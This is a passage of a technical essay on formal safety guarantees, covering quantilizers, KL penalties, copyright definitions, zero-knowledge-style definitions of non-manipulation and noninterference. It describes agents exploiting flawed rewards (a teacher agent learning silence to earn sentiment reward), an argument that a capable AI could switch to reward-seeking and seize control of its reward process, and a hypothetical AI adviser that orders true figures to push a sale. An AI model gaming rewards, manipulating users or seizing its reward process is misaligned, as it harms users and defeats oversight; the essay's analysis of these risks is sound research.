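Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, a virtual robot had to hop forwards but was rewarded for leaning forwards. In another, a pinball player could earn unlimited points by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer did not want. Agents that simply maximised the reward exploited the flaw in all three tasks and did worse than the quantilizers. But only the hopping robot with q = 0.01 clearly outperformed plain imitation. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, even in pinball, the only task to which the guarantee applied. The quantilizers learned from a few hundred to a few thousand recorded attempts, so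 they only approximated true quantilizers.

Drawing n actions from the trusted policy and taking the best is a simple way to get the same guarantee. The chance that a particular action a is among the n is at most n × D(a), so taking the best of ten obeys the same limit as a 0.1-quantilizer. For a very small q, this takes too many samples. In the comments on an article in Forethought's newsletter, a coauthor of the article calls training a quantilizer an open problem.

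### KL penalties

Companies that train language models have used a related method. They first train a base model to predict human text. They then use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model to earn a higher reward, such as better ratings from people. To stop the model from drifting too far, they subtract a penalty:

objective = expected reward − λ × KL(π‖β)

Here π is the new policy, β is the base model, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) wrote that all leading language models at the time used this kind of penalty.

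A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as the trusted policy does, so its KL divergence from that policy is at most ln(1/q), which is 2.3 nats for q = 0.1 (one nat is about 1.44 bits). But a limit on KL divergence does not limit this ratio for every action, because KL divergence measures only the average logarithm of the ratio. Suppose the trusted policy has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe. If no ratio could exceed e^10, or about 22,000, the chance could rise to about one in 45,000. If the KL divergence could be up to 10 nats, the chance could rise to about 52%.

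Total variation distance would be a worse choice than KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues proved that an AI limited only by total variation distance makes an action more probable than the base policy does only if that action is the best one for the reward, even if the base policy is completely trustworthy. A finite KL divergence at least rules out anything the base policy would never do, which a limit on total variation distance does not.

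### A close copy of an imitation

The base model, however, only imitates the people its designers trust. Training reduces KL(people‖model), which penalises the model heavily for ruling out something people do but only mildly for allowing something they never do. If the model gives a 1% chance to an action people never take and otherwise matches them, the divergence is only about 0.01. A new policy that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes takes that action.

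Cohen and colleagues show that this can be a serious problem even for an ideal learner. Their learner gives every computable hypothesis about how the trusted people act a starting weight, which halves with each extra bit in the program describing it. It then updates the weights from the people's observed actions. Suppose E is an event that has never happened and is easy to describe, such as the date reaching 1 January 2030.

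For any hypothesis about the people, the proof constructs a second one that makes the same predictions until E happens, then predicts a switch to a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward. Describing the switch takes Δ extra bits, so the second hypothesis starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first. Observations before E fit both hypotheses equally well, so the ratio between their weights stays the same until then. When E happens, the learner therefore gives at least 2^−Δ of its total weight to a switch to reward-seeking. If Δ is 20 bits, this share is about one in a million.

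An AI that makes the switch therefore has a divergence from the imitation of at most Δ bits, however long it continues. In full, the limit is

KL(π‖ξ) ≤ d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ(history)) bits

where π is the reward-seeking policy, ξ is the imitation, K is the length of the shortest program that describes something, U is the utility function and v is the value the policy has to exceed. The constant d covers the code for searching through policies. The trusted people's actual behaviour after E doesn't appear in the formula, so the result applies even if they would never seek reward in this way. The proof limits the probability ratio as well as its average, so a quantilizer that uses such an imitation has the same weakness.

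More data helps very little. The learner can rule out a switch at E only after E has happened, and the AI then has to wait for a different event that hasn't happened yet. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions after training on enormous datasets.

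The theorem is about an idealised learner that no computer could run, and it matters for safety only if near-maximal reward is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues argue that this is plausible for a capable AI, because it could get the most reward by seizing control of the process that determines its reward.

### A teacher who says nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral-8x7B, a language model then close to the state of the art. They trained an agent to write a teacher's side of a conversation, while the original model wrote the student's side. A small sentiment model scored the positivity of the student's replies from 0 to 1, and this score was the agent's reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens. The agent had a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats of KL divergence from the original model for the whole conversation, instead of a penalty.

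The agents with a 20-nat budget learned to say nothing. When the teacher was silent, the student was too, and the sentiment model scored the student's empty reply as neutral, which earned a reliable reward of 0.5. Silence was improbable under the original model at first, so the agents used much of their budget on the first few empty messages. After that, the original model also assigned silence a high probability, so further empty messages used little of the budget. These agents also switched from double to single spacing to fit more replies into the conversation. The agents with a 10-nat budget moved in the same direction with less success.

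GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of conversations. The table shows how often it preferred each side.

| Comparison | Better teacher | More complex behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats v. original model | 11.3% v. 88.7% | 4.0% v. 96.0% |
| 10 nats v. original model | 15.3% v. 84.7% | 29.0% v. 71.0% |
| 20 nats v. 10 nats | 17.7% v. 82.3% | 14.3% v. 85.7% |

A budget of 10 nats is enough to turn a one-in-22,000 event into a certainty. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing, so the agents probably differed more from human behaviour than from the model's imitation of it. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the 10-nat agents were silent about as often and the 20-nat agents more often, even though the divergence per token was lower. Designers who track only the divergence per token could therefore miss a permanent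 change in behaviour.

The experiment supports the claim that an agent can shift an imitation towards simple, unhuman behaviour with little divergence from the original. It does not test the claim that behaviour earning near-maximal reward has a short description, because silence is not simple as a result of its high reward.

### Asking for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitation. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the trusted person and takes each action with the lowest probability that any hypothesis gives it. The rest of the time, it asks the person what to do. Suppose one hypothesis gives two actions probabilities of 90% and 10%, and another gives them 60% and 40%. The cautious imitation takes the first action 60% of the time and the second 10% of the time, and asks for help the remaining 30%.

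As long as the true hypothesis is in the set, the cautious imitation never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. Any policy's KL divergence from the imitation is then at least as large as its divergence from the person, so a limit on the first is also a limit on the second. This prevents the switch to reward-seeking if the person would never take that action, because the imitation then gives it a probability of zero.

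The cautious imitator comes from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, who studied it without any reward. It learns while acting in a world that never restarts, so one serious mistake could be permanent. A hypothesis belongs to the set if its weight is at least α times the total weight of all the hypotheses that are at least as probable, including itself. If the true hypothesis starts with weight w, it stays in the set forever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w. Let θ_t be the probability of asking for help at step t, and |A| the number of actions. Then

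expected value of Σ θ_t³ ≤ |A| × α^−3 × (24/w + 12)

The sum is finite, so the requests become rarer over time. In a simulated test, the imitator learned from a travel agent who recommended restaurants to three clients, any of whom would quit if the recommendations stopped matching their tastes. The imitator considered about 530,000 hypotheses. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,000 of which required a recommendation, it asked for help about 487 times on average. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

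The theorem permits far more requests than this. With two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.001, the limit on the sum is about 4.8 trillion, so the theorem would allow the imitator to ask for help at every step for longer than anyone would use it. For the travel agent, the limit is about 10^50 if all the hypotheses start with equal weight.

Another theorem shows that if a harmful event would be extremely unlikely with the person in charge, it stays unlikely with the imitator in charge. But with the same w and α, over 100 steps, the theorem's limit on the event's probability falls below 100% only if that probability under the person is less than about 10^−158,000. A more useful limit follows from the way the imitator works. If the true hypothesis is in the set, each action is at most 1 + θ_t times as probable as it would be under the person, counting the actions the person chooses when asked. An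 imitator that asks for help 1% of the time over 100 steps can therefore make any outcome at most 2.7 times as probable.

These guarantees are stronger than a KL penalty because they compare the AI with the actual person, but they hold only if the AI's hypotheses include the true one. The designers also have to choose α without knowing w, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda have no general advice on how. The ideal version of the imitator requires too much computation, and the 2024 paper found no practical way to approximate it for language models. Combining several models might help, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible. The imitator also needs someone to answer its questions, and a policy that must stay close to human behaviour may not be able to do much that people can't.

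### A model that never saw the work

Copyright provides another test of whether closeness to a harmless alternative can stand in for a rule. To prove infringement in the United States, a copyright holder has to show that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar. Two poets who independently write the same poem don't infringe each other's copyright. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, therefore compare a model with a safe model that never saw the work during training. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x, every output y and every copyrighted work C,

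p(y | x) ≤ 2^k × safe_C(y | x)

This limit is the same as the quantilizer's with q = 2^−k, although the definition also allows other measures, including KL divergence. If k = 10 and the safe model would reproduce a page of a novel by accident with probability 10^−50, the model does so with probability at most about 10^−47.

Like the quantilizer's limit, the near access-freeness limit is one-sided. It also applies to a model's outputs, whereas differential privacy would apply to the trained model itself. A near access-free model could therefore store every work it has seen, as long as it doesn't reproduce them.

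Training a separate safe model for every work would be too expensive. Vyas and colleagues instead split the training data in two, so that each work appears in only one half, and train a model on each half. They then combine the two models, q₁ and q₂:

p(y | x) = min( q₁(y | x), q₂(y | x) ) / Z(x)

Z(x) equals 1 minus the total variation distance between the two models' output distributions, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose each model outputs a different memorised poem half the time, and otherwise both produce the same ordinary text. Each poem has probability zero under the model that wasn't trained on it, so the combined model never outputs either poem. Z(x) is ½, so the ordinary text becomes twice as probable as it was under either model, and k is 1.

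Both the cautious imitator and the copyright method take the lowest probability. The imitator defers to a person with the leftover probability, whereas the copyright method rescales its output probabilities so they sum to one.

### Copying that the definition allows

The rescaling can cause the copying that the method is meant to prevent. Aloni Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proved that a model produced by this method can reproduce a work in full when someone describes only its ideas, which copyright does not protect. Suppose a user asks for a rhyming story about finding one's way in life. The model whose data included *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* always responds with that book, while the other model almost always writes a new story and produces the book's exact words with probability 10^−100. The book is the only output that both models could produce, so rescaling raises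 its probability from 10^−100 to 1. The formal guarantee still holds, but only with k = 332 for this prompt, which is too weak to prevent the copying.

A small k for every prompt would prevent this, but it would not prevent copying spread over many prompts. Aloni Cohen proved that for any k above zero, there are near access-free models from which a user can recover the entire training set. For example, suppose the safe model answers every prompt with a fair coin flip, and the real model slightly favours heads or tails depending on one bit of a book. With k = 0.01, the real model can give heads a probability of about 50.35%. After about 56,000 such answers, a user can read the bit with a 5% chance of error, then move on to the next bit. Near access-freeness has no composition theorem that would keep the total leakage small.

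*Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2023) objects that such definitions measure the wrong thing. Copyright law allows, and sometimes encourages, authors to use a work's ideas and facts, and in some circumstances its wording, as in parodies, short quotations and research. A limit on a work's influence restricts these permitted uses along with the forbidden ones. It can also miss infringement, for example if a model was never trained on a novel but was trained on an unauthorised adaptation that contains much of its text.

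Near access-freeness can rule out originality. A model that always writes the same entirely new poem infringes nobody's copyright, but if none of the safe models would write that poem, the model fails the definition however large k, the allowed divergence from the safe models, is. Choosing different safe models doesn't solve the problem of permitted influence. Elkin-Koren and colleagues proved that if a protected work influences its own safe model, it must also influence the safe models for all the other works.

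Aloni Cohen accepts that copyright can't be reduced to privacy and proposes a narrower guarantee for users who would not copy without the model's help. In copyright law, a clean room is a setting in which people design a product without access to the original. Cohen's definition compares what a user finally produces with a model trained on all the data (the real situation) and with a model whose training data excludes one copyrighted work and everything derived from it (the clean room). Roughly, a user is β-blameless if their probability of copying in the clean room is at most β, whichever work is excluded. A training method is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user has a probability of at most κ of copying anything in the real situation. The comparison includes all the user's prompts, so it also covers leaks that build up over a long conversation.

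Aloni Cohen proved that differentially private training meets this definition if at most one item in the training data derives from any copyrighted work. The probability of copying is then at most about e^ε × β × N, where N is the number of copyrighted works represented in the data. With ε = 5 and N = 200,000, e^ε × N is about 30 million. Someone writing a wedding toast who accepts a 10% risk of copying would therefore need a β of about 3 × 10^−9, and a novelist who accepts a one-in-a-billion risk would need about 3 × 10^−17. The paper gives 10^−6 and 10^−15 for these two cases, which are larger than its formula allows. Cohen guesses that a conscientious user could achieve a β between 10^−6 and 10^−9, so the novelist would have to work without the model. Removing duplicates thoroughly enough to meet the one-item condition is also unrealistic for the huge datasets that large models need.

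These repairs change the view and the baseline, but which similarities matter and which works derive from others are still legal questions. Aloni Cohen treats the answers as inputs to the mathematics. Under stated assumptions, a distance can then be used to give a sufficient condition for avoiding infringement, though not a definition of infringement.

One legal objection, which Aloni Cohen attributes to Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, is that people who copy a work can't defend themselves by showing they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. The same objection applies to an AI that stays close to a trusted policy. If trusted financial advisers mislead 5% of their clients, an AI that imitates them perfectly also misleads 5%, and a 0.1-quantilizer may mislead half.

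## Can manipulation be ruled out the way zero-knowledge proofs rule out leakage?

An AI modelled on real financial advisers inherits their faults. Cryptographers often avoid this kind of problem by comparing a system with an imaginary one that is secure by definition and that nobody has to build. *How To Simulate It* (Lindell, 2017) introduces this method, called simulation, using encryption as an example. It is hard to define precisely what it means for an eavesdropper to learn nothing from a scrambled message, because the eavesdropper may already know something about the text, such as that it is in English. The definition therefore compares two eavesdroppers with the same background knowledge. One sees the scrambled message, and the other sees only its length. The encryption is secure if, for any fact about the text, the second eavesdropper can work it out almost as often as the first.

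To prove that a scheme meets this definition, cryptographers construct the second eavesdropper from the first. The second eavesdropper encrypts a string of zeros as long as the real text, runs a copy of the first eavesdropper on the result, and outputs the copy's answer. If nobody can tell an encryption of zeros from an encryption of the real text, the copy answers much as the original would. The second eavesdropper is called a simulator, a procedure that reproduces an observer's view without access to the secret.

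People also come to a conversation with their own beliefs, so a definition of manipulation has to separate what the AI added from what they already believed. Zero-knowledge definitions use simulation to make a similar separation for secrets, between what the proof reveals and what the verifier could have computed without it.

### Proving a claim and revealing nothing else

Rothe (2002), in *Some Facets of Complexity Theory and Cryptography*, asks how people can prove that they know a secret without revealing it, for example to prove their identity. In an interactive proof, a prover exchanges messages with a verifier, who then accepts or rejects a claim. The proof must be complete, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, and sound, meaning that not even a dishonest prover can convince the verifier of a false claim, except with a tiny probability. A zero-knowledge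 proof also ensures that the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true.

Lindell's main example is about colouring. Suppose a map has 20 countries and 50 borders, and the prover claims that three colours are enough to colour it without giving any two neighbours the same colour. The prover knows such a colouring but wants to keep it secret. They repeat the following round many times:

1. The prover swaps the three colours at random, so that everything red might become blue, and seals each country's colour in its own envelope.
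2. The verifier picks a border at random.
3. The prover opens the envelopes of the two countries that share this border.
4. The verifier checks that the colours differ.

If no valid colouring exists, at least one border will fail the check, so the verifier has at least a 1 in 50 chance of catching a cheating prover in each round. After 1,000 rounds, the prover's chance of escaping detection is less than two in a billion.

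The verifier sees only two different random colours in each round, which suggests that the colouring stays secret. The proof of this uses a simulator that isn't given a valid colouring. The simulator guesses which border the verifier will pick, puts two different random colours in the envelopes for that border, and puts zeros in the rest. If the guess is right, it opens the two envelopes. If not, it rewinds the verifier to its state before the round and tries again. A correct guess takes 50 attempts on average. Lindell compares rewinding to restoring a saved snapshot of a virtual machine.

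After the simulator deletes the failed attempts, the remaining record has exactly the same probability distribution as the record of a real proof. The verifier could have produced such a record alone, so the prover reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim. Real protocols use a form of encryption instead of envelopes, which makes the two records computationally indistinguishable but not identical in distribution.

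The simulator can produce a convincing record even if no valid colouring exists. The proof is still sound, because a real prover can't rewind the verifier.

### Trusted parties and everything outside the protocol

Simulation also works when the participants are supposed to learn something. Suppose three colleagues want to know their average salary without telling one another what they earn. Ideally, each would privately tell a trustworthy outsider their salary, and the outsider would announce the average. Without such an outsider, they follow a protocol for exchanging messages with one another. The protocol is secure if any damage a cheating participant can do could also be done in the ideal version with the outsider.

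*Universally Composable Security* (Canetti, 2001) calls the ideal version a "formal specification" of what security requires. The ideal version also determines what the definition allows. Any two of the colleagues could use the average and their own salaries to calculate the third colleague's. The definition doesn't count this as a leak, since they could do the same in the ideal version after hearing the outsider's announcement.

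Early definitions of this kind considered one run of a protocol in isolation. Some natural protocols meet these definitions but become insecure when an attacker coordinates just two simultaneous runs. Canetti therefore adds an "environment", a program that represents everything outside the protocol, including other protocols and human users. The environment supplies the inputs, exchanges messages with the attacker throughout the run, and then guesses whether it interacted with the real protocol or the ideal version. The protocol is secure if, for every attacker, there is a simulator that leaves every efficient environment practically unable to tell the two apart.

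Because the environment takes part throughout, the simulator can't rewind it. A protocol that meets this stricter standard stays secure when it runs alongside any number of others, a property called universal composability. But Canetti's later survey, *Treading the Impossible*, points out that many tasks provably can't meet the standard unless the participants already have some set-up that they all trust.

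### A simulator for advice

A search of research papers for this reference found no published definition of non-manipulation based on a simulator. The closest work it found was *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024), which describes training an AI prover together with a simulator. The simulator receives only the correct answer to the question, and the prover earns a higher reward if the simulator can imitate the prover's conversation with a verifier. In a small test on graphs, a larger weight on this part of the reward tended to go with a smaller difference between real and simulated conversations. Hammond and Adam-Day propose using it to stop people from copying a model by questioning it, not to prevent manipulation.

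The definition that follows is therefore this reference's own. Let F be the facts that an AI is meant to convey, and B a user's later beliefs and choices. The AI is non-manipulative if there is a simulator that receives F, but nothing else from the AI, and for every user satisfies

distance( B after talking with the AI, B after dealing with the simulator ) ≤ tolerance

Nobody can observe beliefs directly, so the view has to consist of behaviour. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes a behavioural substitute for belief that Ward and colleagues proposed, in which a person accepts a claim if they act as though they were certain of it. Someone who would act the same way whether the claim was true or false gives no evidence of whether they believe it. The view therefore misses any belief that doesn't yet affect a choice, even if it will matter later.

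Suppose an AI adviser earns a commission on an investment fund. The fund gained 12% in five of the last ten years and lost 8% in the other five, an average return of 2%. A savings account pays 3%. The adviser accurately reports all ten annual returns but lists the good years first. The customer gives the first five figures twice as much weight as the rest, estimates the fund's return at 5.3%, and buys it.

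The definition does not rule this out. The simulator also has the ten figures, so it can sort them the same way, show them to the customer and make the same sale, which makes the distance zero. Zero-knowledge limits the information that messages carry, and the sorted list carries none beyond the figures. Flattery and false urgency would also satisfy the definition, because a simulator can write flattering or urgent messages without knowing any secret.

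To classify the adviser as manipulative, the definition has to restrict how the simulator presents the facts. The simulator then becomes an ideal adviser, like the outsider who announces the average salary. If this ideal adviser lists the figures in random order, the customer buys only when at least four of the first five are from good years. This happens in 26 of the 252 equally likely arrangements of good and bad years. The real adviser makes the sale every time, so the total variation distance is about 0.90, though this value depends on the choice of ideal adviser.

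| How the ideal adviser presents the fund | Chance of a sale | Distance from the real adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Any order it likes, including good years first | up to 100% | 0 |
| Random order | 10.3% | 0.90 |
| Average return only | 0% | 1 |
| Order of date, if the good years came first | 100% | 0 |

### What the ideal adviser leaves unsettled

"Announce the average" is a short specification that the three colleagues can easily agree on. But a specification of ideal advice has to say which kinds of influence are legitimate, which is the question the definition was supposed to settle. Someone who shouts that a building is on fire will get more people out than someone who mentions it in a flat voice. If the ideal adviser uses the flat voice, the shout counts as manipulation. The mathematics of simulation provides no way to choose between the two voices, though philosophical accounts of manipulation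 offer competing ways to do so.

The choice of facts raises the same problem. If the AI chooses F, it can choose the true fact that "the fund gained 12% in five of the last ten years". An ideal adviser who passes on only this fact would also sell the user the fund. Someone other than the AI therefore has to decide which facts the user should receive.

Even with an agreed ideal, "for every user" is a very strict condition. It includes a user who buys the fund if the adviser's message contains an even number of letters. More generally, if any efficient test can distinguish the AI's messages from the ideal adviser's, some possible user bases a decision on that test. So the AI can meet the definition only if its messages are practically indistinguishable from the ideal ones, even in word choice. Cryptographers want this strictness because a spy might exploit any difference. Rothe uses a weaker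 definition of zero-knowledge that covers only verifiers who follow the rules, but says this is not very realistic for most cryptographic purposes. A designer of an AI adviser could similarly consider only realistic users, but would then need to know how they respond.

A simulator can rewind a program to an earlier state, but a customer who has read the good years first can't read the list again as if for the first time. Universal composability avoids rewinding, and its environment already includes human users, but its proofs don't require predicting what those users will do. The proofs assume only that no efficient environment, with or without people, can solve certain hard mathematical problems, such as breaking an encryption scheme. We can't use such assumptions to determine whether sorting a list by return leads people to buy a fund, because that depends on psychology.

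Researchers could try to replace people with simulated users, which they already use to evaluate and train AI systems. *The Indispensable Role of User Simulation in the Pursuit of AGI* (2025) suggests that copying human behaviour flawlessly across all tasks is probably as hard as building artificial general intelligence. Imperfect simulated users are weakest at representing changes in belief, which the definition measures. *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) lists as open questions how to represent what users know and how they learn during a conversation. *KnowSim* (2026) introduces simulated users that learn and compares them with three simpler kinds based on the same language model. The most detailed of the three has a profile of how the user communicates and what they know at the start, but no mechanism for updating that knowledge, so a test with such users could easily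 miss a change in belief. A very accurate simulated user would create a different danger, because a manipulator could try thousands of phrasings on it and keep the one that worked best.

The definition also has to allow useful answers. In a zero-knowledge proof, the simulator has the same kind of limits on computing power as the verifier, so the verifier learns nothing it couldn't have worked out alone once it knew the claim was true. But people usually consult an adviser for things they couldn't have worked out alone. If a programmer asks whether some code has a bug, a zero-knowledge proof would show that it has one without revealing where, while a helpful reviewer would point to the line.

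Adding the location of the bug to F allows the helpful answer, but it's not obvious how much else F should include. If F contains the AI's answer word for word, the simulator can repeat it and every AI passes. If F contains only the conclusion, the AI isn't allowed to explain anything that would change what the user does. Somebody has to decide how much to include between these extremes for each kind of question.

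### Why soundness is not enough

Zero-knowledge also protects the wrong party. It keeps an honest prover's secret from a prying verifier, but in manipulation the AI is the prover, and the user who needs protection is the verifier. The standard definition assumes that the prover follows the protocol, so it does not cover a dishonest prover who, for example, chooses the colours in the envelopes to spell out a message instead of choosing them at random.

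| Property | Who may be dishonest | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Nobody | The verifier rejecting a true claim |
| Soundness | The prover | The verifier accepting a false claim |
| Zero-knowledge | The verifier | The verifier learning more than that the claim is true |
| Non-manipulation | The prover | Improper influence, including by true claims |

Only soundness protects the verifier from a dishonest prover, and it covers only the verifier's decision to accept or reject a single claim. The adviser could give a sound proof of each of the ten annual returns and still list the good years first. Soundness doesn't restrict which true claims the prover chooses, how it presents them, or what else the verifier comes to believe.

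The guarantee also assumes that the verifier is a fixed procedure that carries out its checks whatever the prover sends. A person might skip a check because the prover seems friendly or the explanation is long, so claiming soundness for a human verifier requires evidence that the person will carry out the checks.

Training an AI to take part in such proofs may even make it more manipulative. In Hammond and Adam-Day's basic protocol, the prover is rewarded when the verifier accepts a claim, whether the claim is true or false, and the verifier learns to resist the false ones. Hammond and Adam-Day tested this and other protocols with GPT-4o as the prover and the weaker GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, which had to decide whether a Python program met its specification. Half of the programs contained a subtle bug. The two most successful protocols improved the verifier's accuracy by around 11% over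 a verifier trained alone. But Hammond and Adam-Day warn that the method fundamentally involves training a powerful prover to mislead a weaker verifier, and that it could also lead to the manipulation of people.

A real protocol can sometimes achieve the ideal version by placing a trusted program between the AI and the user. In the fund example, the AI could send the ten returns to a small program that checks them against public records and displays them in random order. The customer would never see the AI's words, so the AI could withhold the figures but not choose their order. This works even if the AI is dishonest, but only for questions whose answers fit a form designed in advance, so it would not help a programmer who needs an explanation.

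### Games instead of simulators

Cryptographers also define security through games, in which an attacker tries to make a system do something forbidden. This kind of definition needs only a rule for deciding who has won, not a simulator or an ideal adviser. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a game for AI systems in general. It uses a rule, or predicate, φ, whose inputs are the user's prompt, the context (such as system instructions or emails that an agent has read) and the AI's result. The value of φ is 1 if the result is correct, useful and harmless, and 0 otherwise.

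An AI is p-complete if it gives a valid result with probability at least p when nobody interferes. This has to hold for every efficient way of choosing the prompt and context without seeing the trained model. In the security game, an attacker chooses the prompt. Depending on the version, the attacker may also see the model, tamper with its training data or insert text into the context. The attacker wins if the result is invalid, except when the win is trivial. For example, it doesn't count if the attacker trains the AI on the claim that elephants can fly and then asks whether they can. The attacker's advantage is

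Adv = Pr(the attacker wins) − (1 − p)

If an AI fails 2% of the time in normal use and an attacker can make it fail 30% of the time, the advantage is 0.28. Subtracting normal failures separates the attacker's contribution from the AI's own mistakes, but it also makes an unreliable AI look secure. If the AI failed 50% of the time in normal use, the same 30% failure rate under attack would give an advantage of −0.2. A low advantage would therefore be little reason to trust an adviser that misleads half its customers without any attacker.

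Villa and colleagues use the framework to argue that keeping training data confidential conflicts with completeness. Their proof considers a classifier trained on n labelled pictures of cats and dogs. Someone changes the labels one at a time until every cat carries the label "dog" and every dog the label "cat". Suppose that an observer who sees the trained model can tell whether any one label was changed with probability at most ½ + g. Each change can then alter the chance of a given answer by at most 2g, and all n changes by at most 2ng. But a classifier trained on swapped labels ought to give swapped answers. If it is right with probability p before the swap, the chance that it gives the original answer has to fall from p to 1 − p. Therefore

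p − (1 − p) ≤ 2ng, which means p ≤ ½ + ng

If g is negligible in the cryptographic sense, the classifier is hardly better than a coin flip. Villa and colleagues conclude that the current approach to confidentiality is incompatible with usefulness, but that is too general, because the bound allows a perfect classifier once ng reaches ½. Under differential privacy with ε = 0.1, an observer can guess correctly up to 52.5% of the time, so g is 0.025 and the bound doesn't limit accuracy for training sets of more than 20 pictures. The conflict arises only if each record's influence has to be far smaller than 1/n. By the same arithmetic, if each message may have only a negligible effect on what a user believes, a conversation of realistic length can't teach the user anything.

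### A proposer and a filter

Villa and colleagues also prove a theorem about combining two AIs. One proposes an answer, and the other accepts or rejects it. If the filter rejects the answer, the user receives an empty one. A designer could, for instance, train the proposer to be useful and the filter to recognise manipulation. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two AIs' completeness, and Adv₁ and Adv₂ the largest advantages an attacker can have against them. The theorem gives two limits for the combination:

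p ≥ p₁ + p₂ − 1

Pr(the attacker wins) ≤ Adv₁ + (1 − p₁) + Adv₂ + (1 − p₂)

If each AI works 98% of the time and no attacker has an advantage above 0.01 against either, the combination works at least 96% of the time, and an attacker succeeds at most 6% of the time. Designers could then test and improve the two parts separately.

The limits hold only if an empty answer counts as valid. Suppose every answer from the proposer is useful but manipulative, and the filter recognises manipulation perfectly. Both AIs do their jobs without error, so p₁ and p₂ are 1 and the theorem implies that the combination always succeeds, but the user always receives an empty answer. The proof sketch omits this case because it covers only those in which one of the two AIs fails. Counting an empty answer as a success repairs the theorem, but then a high p no longer means that the AI is useful.

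The theorem also takes φ as given. Villa and colleagues state that no program can implement φ, and that users, developers and regulators may disagree about how it should be defined. Without some other oversight, the company that provides the AI decides. Like the ideal adviser in the simulation definition, the predicate therefore already contains the answer to the disputed question of which influence is acceptable. Human judges can stand in for φ by evaluating examples, but the guarantee then covers only what those judges would approve. Whether a filter that matches their judgement can exist is a separate problem.

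φ is also limited as a test for manipulation because it applies to one result at a time. An honest adviser who lists the fund's returns in random order will put all five good years first in one of every 252 conversations, on average. If φ allows that list, it also allows an adviser who uses it every time. Forbidding the list would barely affect the honest adviser, but the dishonest one could switch to any of the 25 other arrangements that lead to a sale. Forbidding all 26 would bias the advice in the other direction, because no customer of this kind would ever buy the fund. The dishonest adviser differs from the honest one only in how often it uses these lists, so detecting the difference requires comparing many conversations.

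## What does noninterference demand of an AI agent?

Noninterference compares a system with a harmless alternative, which is the same system with one party's actions deleted. Nobody has to specify ideal advice, as they do for the simulation-based definition of non-manipulation. Computer scientists developed noninterference to keep secrets in shared computers, and researchers now use it to protect AI agents from malicious text. It can also define low impact, at least inside a computer, if the deleted actions are the agent's own.

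### Deleting one user's commands

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, describe a computer as a machine with users, commands and states. A history w lists who gave which command, in order. Let out_u(w) be what user u sees after history w, and let p_G(w) be the same history without the commands of a group of users G. The group G does not interfere with u if, for every possible history w,

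out_u(w) = out_u(p_G(w))

Suppose Alice and Bob share a disk with 10 free blocks. Bob can't open Alice's files, but he can ask how much space is free. Alice saves a file that takes up 3 blocks, then Bob asks and sees 7. Without Alice's command he would have seen 10, so Alice interferes with Bob. A malicious program running under Alice's name could send Bob her secrets by saving files of different sizes. File permissions don't prevent this. If each user has a separate quota of 5 blocks instead, Bob sees 5 whatever Alice does.

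Checking every history one by one is impossible, because there is no limit on their length. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, proves a version of Goguen and Meseguer's "unwinding theorem", which replaces this task with checks on single commands. Group together the machine's states that look the same to Bob. Alice does not interfere with Bob if three conditions hold:

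- In any two states that look the same to Bob, his commands give him the same output.
- None of Alice's commands changes how the state looks to Bob.
- If two states look the same to Bob, they still look the same after any one command is carried out in both.

A machine with ten commands has ten billion possible ten-step histories, but a designer who uses the theorem has to consider only the ten commands and the states in which someone might give them.

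### Chance, partial leaks and exceptions

*A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (Tschantz, Datta and colleagues, 2014) uses a probabilistic version of the definition for systems that behave partly at random. If two sequences of inputs differ only in what Alice does, the probability distribution of what Bob sees must be the same. Suppose a shared printer makes Bob wait 50% of the time when Alice isn't using it and 51% when she is. The printer fails the definition, although no single wait can prove whether Alice is using it. The total variation distance is 0.01, as it was for the two coins in the first section, so Bob would need about 27,000 independent print jobs to tell with 5% error whether Alice was printing throughout.

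A partial leak can be measured by total variation distance or in bits. If Bob can receive only one of n possible answers, each answer gives him at most log₂ n bits, which is 1 bit for a yes-or-no answer and 3 bits for a choice of eight. Small leaks add up, and 128 yes-or-no answers are enough to reveal a 128-bit key.

Most real systems also need deliberate exceptions, known as declassification. Rushby gives the example of a device that encrypts messages before they enter a network. The text must pass through the encryption unit, but the address must bypass it so that the network can deliver the message. In Rushby's definition, the unencrypted side may affect the network only if the encryption unit or the bypass acts in between. Similarly, secret documents may reach ordinary staff only through a trusted "downgrader". A downgrader that released every document would satisfy this policy, because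 the policy doesn't specify what these components must do. Rushby treats that as a separate problem.

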